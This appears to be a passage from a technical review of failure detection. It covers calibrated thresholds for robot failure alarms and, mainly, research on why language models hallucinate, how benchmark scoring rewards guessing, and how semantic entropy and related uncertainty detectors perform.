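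The guarantee also does not cover successful runs in unfamiliar conditions, because these do not come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. FIPER's tests contained many of them. The researchers averaged their results over target rates from 1% to 10%, or 5.5% on average, and compared three kinds of threshold:

| Threshold | Guarantee for familiar runs | Failures detected | Successful runs with a false alarm |
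|---|---|---|---|
| One value for the whole run | Yes | 59% | 13% |
| A band that follows the usual course of the signal | Yes | 72% | 16% |
| A separate value for each time step | No | 91% | 35% |

Both thresholds with a guarantee exceeded their target on this mixture of familiar and unfamiliar runs. The mixture may be one reason. Another may be that the researchers trained the observation check on the same runs they used for calibration, which the guarantee does not allow. The threshold without a guarantee gave the best balance between accuracy and early warning by their measure, so they used it for FIPER's main results.

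Late in a run, bands that change over time may also have no successful runs left to calibrate against, because a successful run ends when the robot finishes the task, while a failed run often continues until time runs out. The program fills the gap by repeating the successful runs' final values. Rao and colleagues found that between 26% and 55% of failed runs in their tests outlasted the longest successful run used for calibration. They therefore calibrated a single value per run, the peak of their accumulated signal, and measured false-alarm rates close to the target.

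Even for familiar runs, the limit applies only to the overall false-alarm rate. Suppose one familiar run in ten involves a choice between two routes, and the signal measures the spread of possible movements. With α = 0.1, the detector could raise an alarm in nearly all of these runs and in none of the others, and the guarantee would still hold.

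## Choosing and guessing in language models

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, but that text can contain too little about a particular fact for a model to learn it. The capital of France appears in the training data many times, while an ordinary person's birthday may appear once, in an obituary, or not at all.

### Facts seen only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) derives a minimum rate of false statements for models that have only been pretrained, meaning trained to predict ordinary text. The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which cannot be predicted from other facts. It assumes that the training data contain no errors and that the model is calibrated, meaning that statements it generates with a given probability appear in real text with that same probability on average.

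Suppose a training set contains 100 million answers to questions about birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people who appear nowhere else in it. If we remove one answer at random, there is a 20% chance that nothing about that person remains. A new answer from the same source has nearly the same chance of concerning someone missing from the training set. A calibrated model must give dates for such people about as often as real text does. It can only guess these dates, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong, so about 20% of its answers are false.

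The model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" for everyone missing from its training data. But that answer would then appear more often in its output than in real text, so the model would not be calibrated.

The general bound, which holds for at least 99% of training sets of n documents, is

false statements ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of true statements / number of false ones) − 7/√n

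For birthdays, the third term is 300/364 = 0.82, so the bound is useless. It works for facts such as who ate what, where and when, because false combinations vastly outnumber true ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to questions and to "I don't know" as an answer, with a much smaller correction. It shows that in the birthday example every calibrated model has an error rate of at least 18.0%, and some calibrated model has an error rate of at most 20.1%.

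The argument does not explain errors on facts that appear many times in the training data, such as the titles of well-known books, or on arithmetic, which follows rules. Models make these errors for other reasons. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, counts letters reliably. Kalai and colleagues therefore attribute the miscounting mainly to a poor model rather than to missing data.

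### Why grading rewards guessing

Developers train models further after pretraining, and this could teach the models to decline when they do not know the answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage declining. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right still has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for declining.

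They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is above t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points, and guessing a birthday has an expected score of about −9. This shows which behaviour the usual scoring favours. How much of the guessing in today's models it causes is a separate question, which would require training similar models under different scoring rules.

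### Avoiding false output and covering all valid output

A model that always produces the same true sentence never makes an error, but it has lost every other mode. Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced a setting for studying this trade-off in 2024. The set of valid outputs is infinite and is one of a known list of candidate sets. The model receives valid examples one at a time, and after each one it can change the set of outputs it may generate.

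In a simple example from *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024), one candidate language is the set of all whole numbers, and each of the others contains every whole number from some starting point upwards. Given 5, 9 and 3, a model can safely generate 10, because every candidate that contains those three numbers also contains 10. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that, for any such list of candidates, some procedure eventually generates only new, valid outputs.

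Covering all the valid outputs is harder. Suppose some procedure eventually does this for every candidate, without invalid outputs. An opponent shows it 0, 1, 2 and so on until it covers exactly the remaining numbers from 0 upwards. This must eventually happen, because the numbers from 0 upwards could be the whole valid set. The opponent then shows −1 and continues upwards until the procedure covers exactly the remaining numbers from −1 upwards, then does the same with −2, and so on. The examples include every whole number, so the valid set is all of them. But the procedure keeps leaving out infinitely many valid numbers, which contradicts the assumption.

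Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that this conflict arises for most interesting lists of candidates. Their proof covers generators for which a program can decide whether a given output is possible, including all models that produce text token by token. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) independently proved a similar result in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, using a weaker definition of coverage. A later paper by Kalavasis and colleagues removes the restriction on generators and shows that full coverage is possible only if a learner could eventually identify the valid set from examples.

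These theorems require a false output to have zero probability, but a valid output needs only a positive probability. Typical language models give every string a positive probability, as Kalai and Vempala note, so they fail the first requirement even if only one output in a billion is false. Unlike the seen-once argument, the theorems therefore give no minimum error rate.

These results also assume that the model sees only valid examples. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that the conflict disappears for every list if the model also sees invalid examples labelled as such. In the number example, learning that 0 is valid and −1 is not settles which numbers are valid. The researchers suggest that feedback after pretraining could provide this kind of information.

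Covering only part of the valid outputs is easier than covering all of them. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, report that one procedure can always cover at least half of the valid outputs, counted along a fixed ranking. No procedure can guarantee more than half, because an opponent who reveals one example for every output can reveal the other half first. But a procedure can cover half of the outputs overall and still leave large gaps, which resemble missing modes. When Kleinberg and Wei required coverage within every sufficiently large region, the best possible guarantee ranged from one half down to zero, depending on the list of candidates.

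Other recent work allows some false outputs. According to *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026), for every error rate, some list of candidates permits that rate but no lower one. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) finds that allowing rare false outputs can make broad coverage possible when valid outputs must also appear soon enough.

### One prompt, two answers

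*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, April 2026) tested how a language model chooses between a true and a false answer. The experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, and 61 prompts with 20 random completions each. Of these prompts, 27 were branching, meaning that at least two completions were correct and at least two were false. The table follows the results for individual prompts rather than the paper's summary, which gives 13 branching prompts with a false premise, a number that does not fit the total of 27.

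| Kind of prompt | Prompts | Branching | All 20 completions false |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | 14 | 12 | 1 |
| Invented people, places or theories | 22 | 8 | 8 |
| Simple facts | 14 | 4 | 0 |
| Arithmetic | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Common misconceptions | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Several reasoning steps | 4 | 0 | 0 |

When asked for the capital of Myanmar, the model gave the correct answer, Naypyidaw, 3 times and a wrong one, such as the former capital Yangon, 17 times. The input was the same each time, so the model's probabilities for the first token were also the same, and only the random draw differed. In 23 of the 25 prompts analysed, the model's predictions in correct and false runs diverged clearly right after the first token was drawn.

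Akarlar then copied the network's internal activations from one run into another at a single layer. Copying from a false run turned as many as 87.5% of correct runs false, while copying from a correct run fixed at most 33.3% of false ones. Akarlar concludes that the model falls into false answers easily and has difficulty recovering from them. But the control tests covered only attempts to fix false runs. Activations from an unrelated prompt might have disrupted correct runs just as often, so the size of the asymmetry is uncertain. The results also come from one small model, and Akarlar classified completions by searching for key phrases, which left many unclassified.

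### Semantic entropy

If a model sometimes gives one answer and sometimes another, sampling repeatedly exposes the disagreement. Comparing the samples word by word would also count harmless differences, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compare meanings instead:

1. Sample about ten answers to the same question.
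2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a language model.
3. Compute the entropy from the share of answers in each group.

(A variant weights the answers by the model's own probabilities.) If all 17 wrong answers about Myanmar were Yangon, the entropy would be 0.61 bits. It would be 0 if all twenty answers were identical and 4.3 if each had a different meaning.

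Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79. Entropy that ignores meaning and a detector trained on the model's internal states each reached 0.69. Grouping answers by meaning sometimes fails. For example, the method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers.

Like other measures of spread, semantic entropy does not distinguish questions with several correct answers from questions the model has not learned to answer. It would be high for "Name a European capital" even if every answer were right. The tests mostly used questions with one correct answer, where disagreement among the model's answers usually means that it has not reliably learned the correct one.

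### Errors that repeat

Semantic entropy is zero if a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Farquhar and colleagues state this limit and aim to detect only arbitrary errors, which change from sample to sample. For Akarlar's invented prompts, twenty false statements about a fictitious "Zilbermann constant" would have high entropy if they all differed and zero if they all agreed, but Akarlar's counts do not distinguish the two cases.

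How often errors repeat depends on which errors a study examines. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) sampled ten answers per question from an 8-billion-parameter model, and about 12% of its false answers were identical in all ten. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined only confident errors, where the average probability per token was at least 0.95. In models further trained to follow instructions, 68.4% of these errors repeated the same false name.

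Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 after pretraining but only 0.51 after instruction training. The drop is surprising because Farquhar and colleagues measured 0.78 to 0.81 on instruction-trained models, including one from the same Mistral family. Huang and colleagues repeatedly sampled answers for confident errors, so their 0.51 may describe cases where the answers hardly vary. It is good evidence for the blind spot but probably not for how the method performs on all questions.

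Errors that a model learned from people are also hard to detect. On questions about common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for detectors trained on the model's internal states.

Confident errors became far more common after instruction training. Huang and colleagues tested five pairs of models, each a pretrained model and its instruction-trained version, on roughly 22,000 factual questions. The pretrained versions each gave 38 to 104 confident wrong answers, and the instruction-trained versions each gave 560 to 2,061, or up to 9.3% of questions. Much of the increase came from the chat format. In three pairs also tested without it, only about 15% to 51% of the increase remained, though the instruction-trained versions still gave 4 to 14 times as many confident wrong answers as the pretrained ones. Kalai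 and Vempala describe later training as lowering hallucination rates while worsening calibration, but the five models Huang and colleagues tested became less calibrated and also gave fewer correct answers. All had 14 billion parameters or fewer, so the rates may not apply to leading models.

### Attempts to measure ignorance

The variance split for ensembles has a counterpart for probabilities of tokens:

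ignorance = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

The measured ignorance is 1 bit if one model is certain of Yangon and another of Naypyidaw, and 0 if both give each city a probability of one half. Training several large language models is too expensive, so Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026) train several small models to imitate a large one in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*. Their estimate adds the disagreement among the small models to the distance between the small models' average prediction and the large model's prediction.

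On school mathematics problems, this reduced the error of the ignorance estimate by up to 37% compared with other methods. But the reference values came from copies of one 8-billion-parameter model with random noise added to the weights. These copies probably share the original's mistakes, so an accurate estimate of their disagreement could still miss a mistake they all make. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) also uses a set of predictors, and takes both the candidate answers and their probabilities from the set instead of sampling one model.

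For questions about pictures, *Revealing Epistemic Uncertainty in MLLMs via Causal-Invariant Masking* (Luo, Tao and colleagues, 2026) crops the picture to the objects mentioned in the question and measures how much the answers shift. A large shift suggests that the model relied on irrelevant background, so the method can expose an error that repeats as long as the background stays the same. On a difficult set of questions, it reached an AUROC of up to 0.768, a small gain over semantic entropy, which reached 0.755 and 0.736 on two models. It would also miss ignorance unrelated to the background, such as when the model doesn't recognise the object.

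Other detectors learn from examples of errors. Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, study models that send each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. They train a detector on how the model chooses its experts and how much the experts disagree, along with more common internal signals. Without repeated sampling, the detector reached an AUROC of up to 0.91 for whole answers and 0.76 for individual tokens. Another language model produced the labels by comparing answers with reference texts. Such a detector learns which internal patterns accompany errors, whatever their cause, so a high AUROC does not show that it measures the model's ignorance.

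It may also learn which kinds of question are difficult. Akarlar predicted each prompt's share of false completions from the network's state before the first token, with a correlation of 0.78. But the correlation was −0.05 within prompts about invented things and −0.20 within prompts with false premises, the two largest groups with many false completions. The network's state therefore mostly indicated the kind of prompt, not whether the model would answer that particular prompt correctly.

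### Where text differs from continuous data

Language models cannot strictly blend two answers, because no token lies between "Yangon" and "Naypyidaw", but they can produce a sequence of tokens that do not belong together. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts each word from only the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", its input is just "out of", which does not determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If "he" and "she" are equally common at the start, the model is wrong at least half the time. Modern models use far more of the preceding text, but the error resembles a six-fingered hand in a generated image, where each part also fits its immediate surroundings.

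Any distribution over whole texts equals a product of next-token probabilities, so a model that chose tokens one at a time with exact probabilities would produce every text at the right rate. Computing those probabilities can be hard, however, because the model may have to choose the first word before it has worked out the rest. Once it has written "Yangon", later tokens depend on that word, whereas a diffusion model can still revise every pixel at later steps.

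Language models can also decline to answer. For most factual questions, "I don't know" is a valid output, and a developer can train the model to produce it. An image generator has no picture that means "I don't know", and a robot needs a separate rule for when to stop.

Declining to answer works only if some signal shows that the answer is doubtful. Huang and colleagues tested five remedies that need no retraining, including cautious instructions, asking the model to correct itself, and rejecting high-entropy answers. At settings that kept at least 97% of correct answers, the remedies removed at most about 8% of confident errors.
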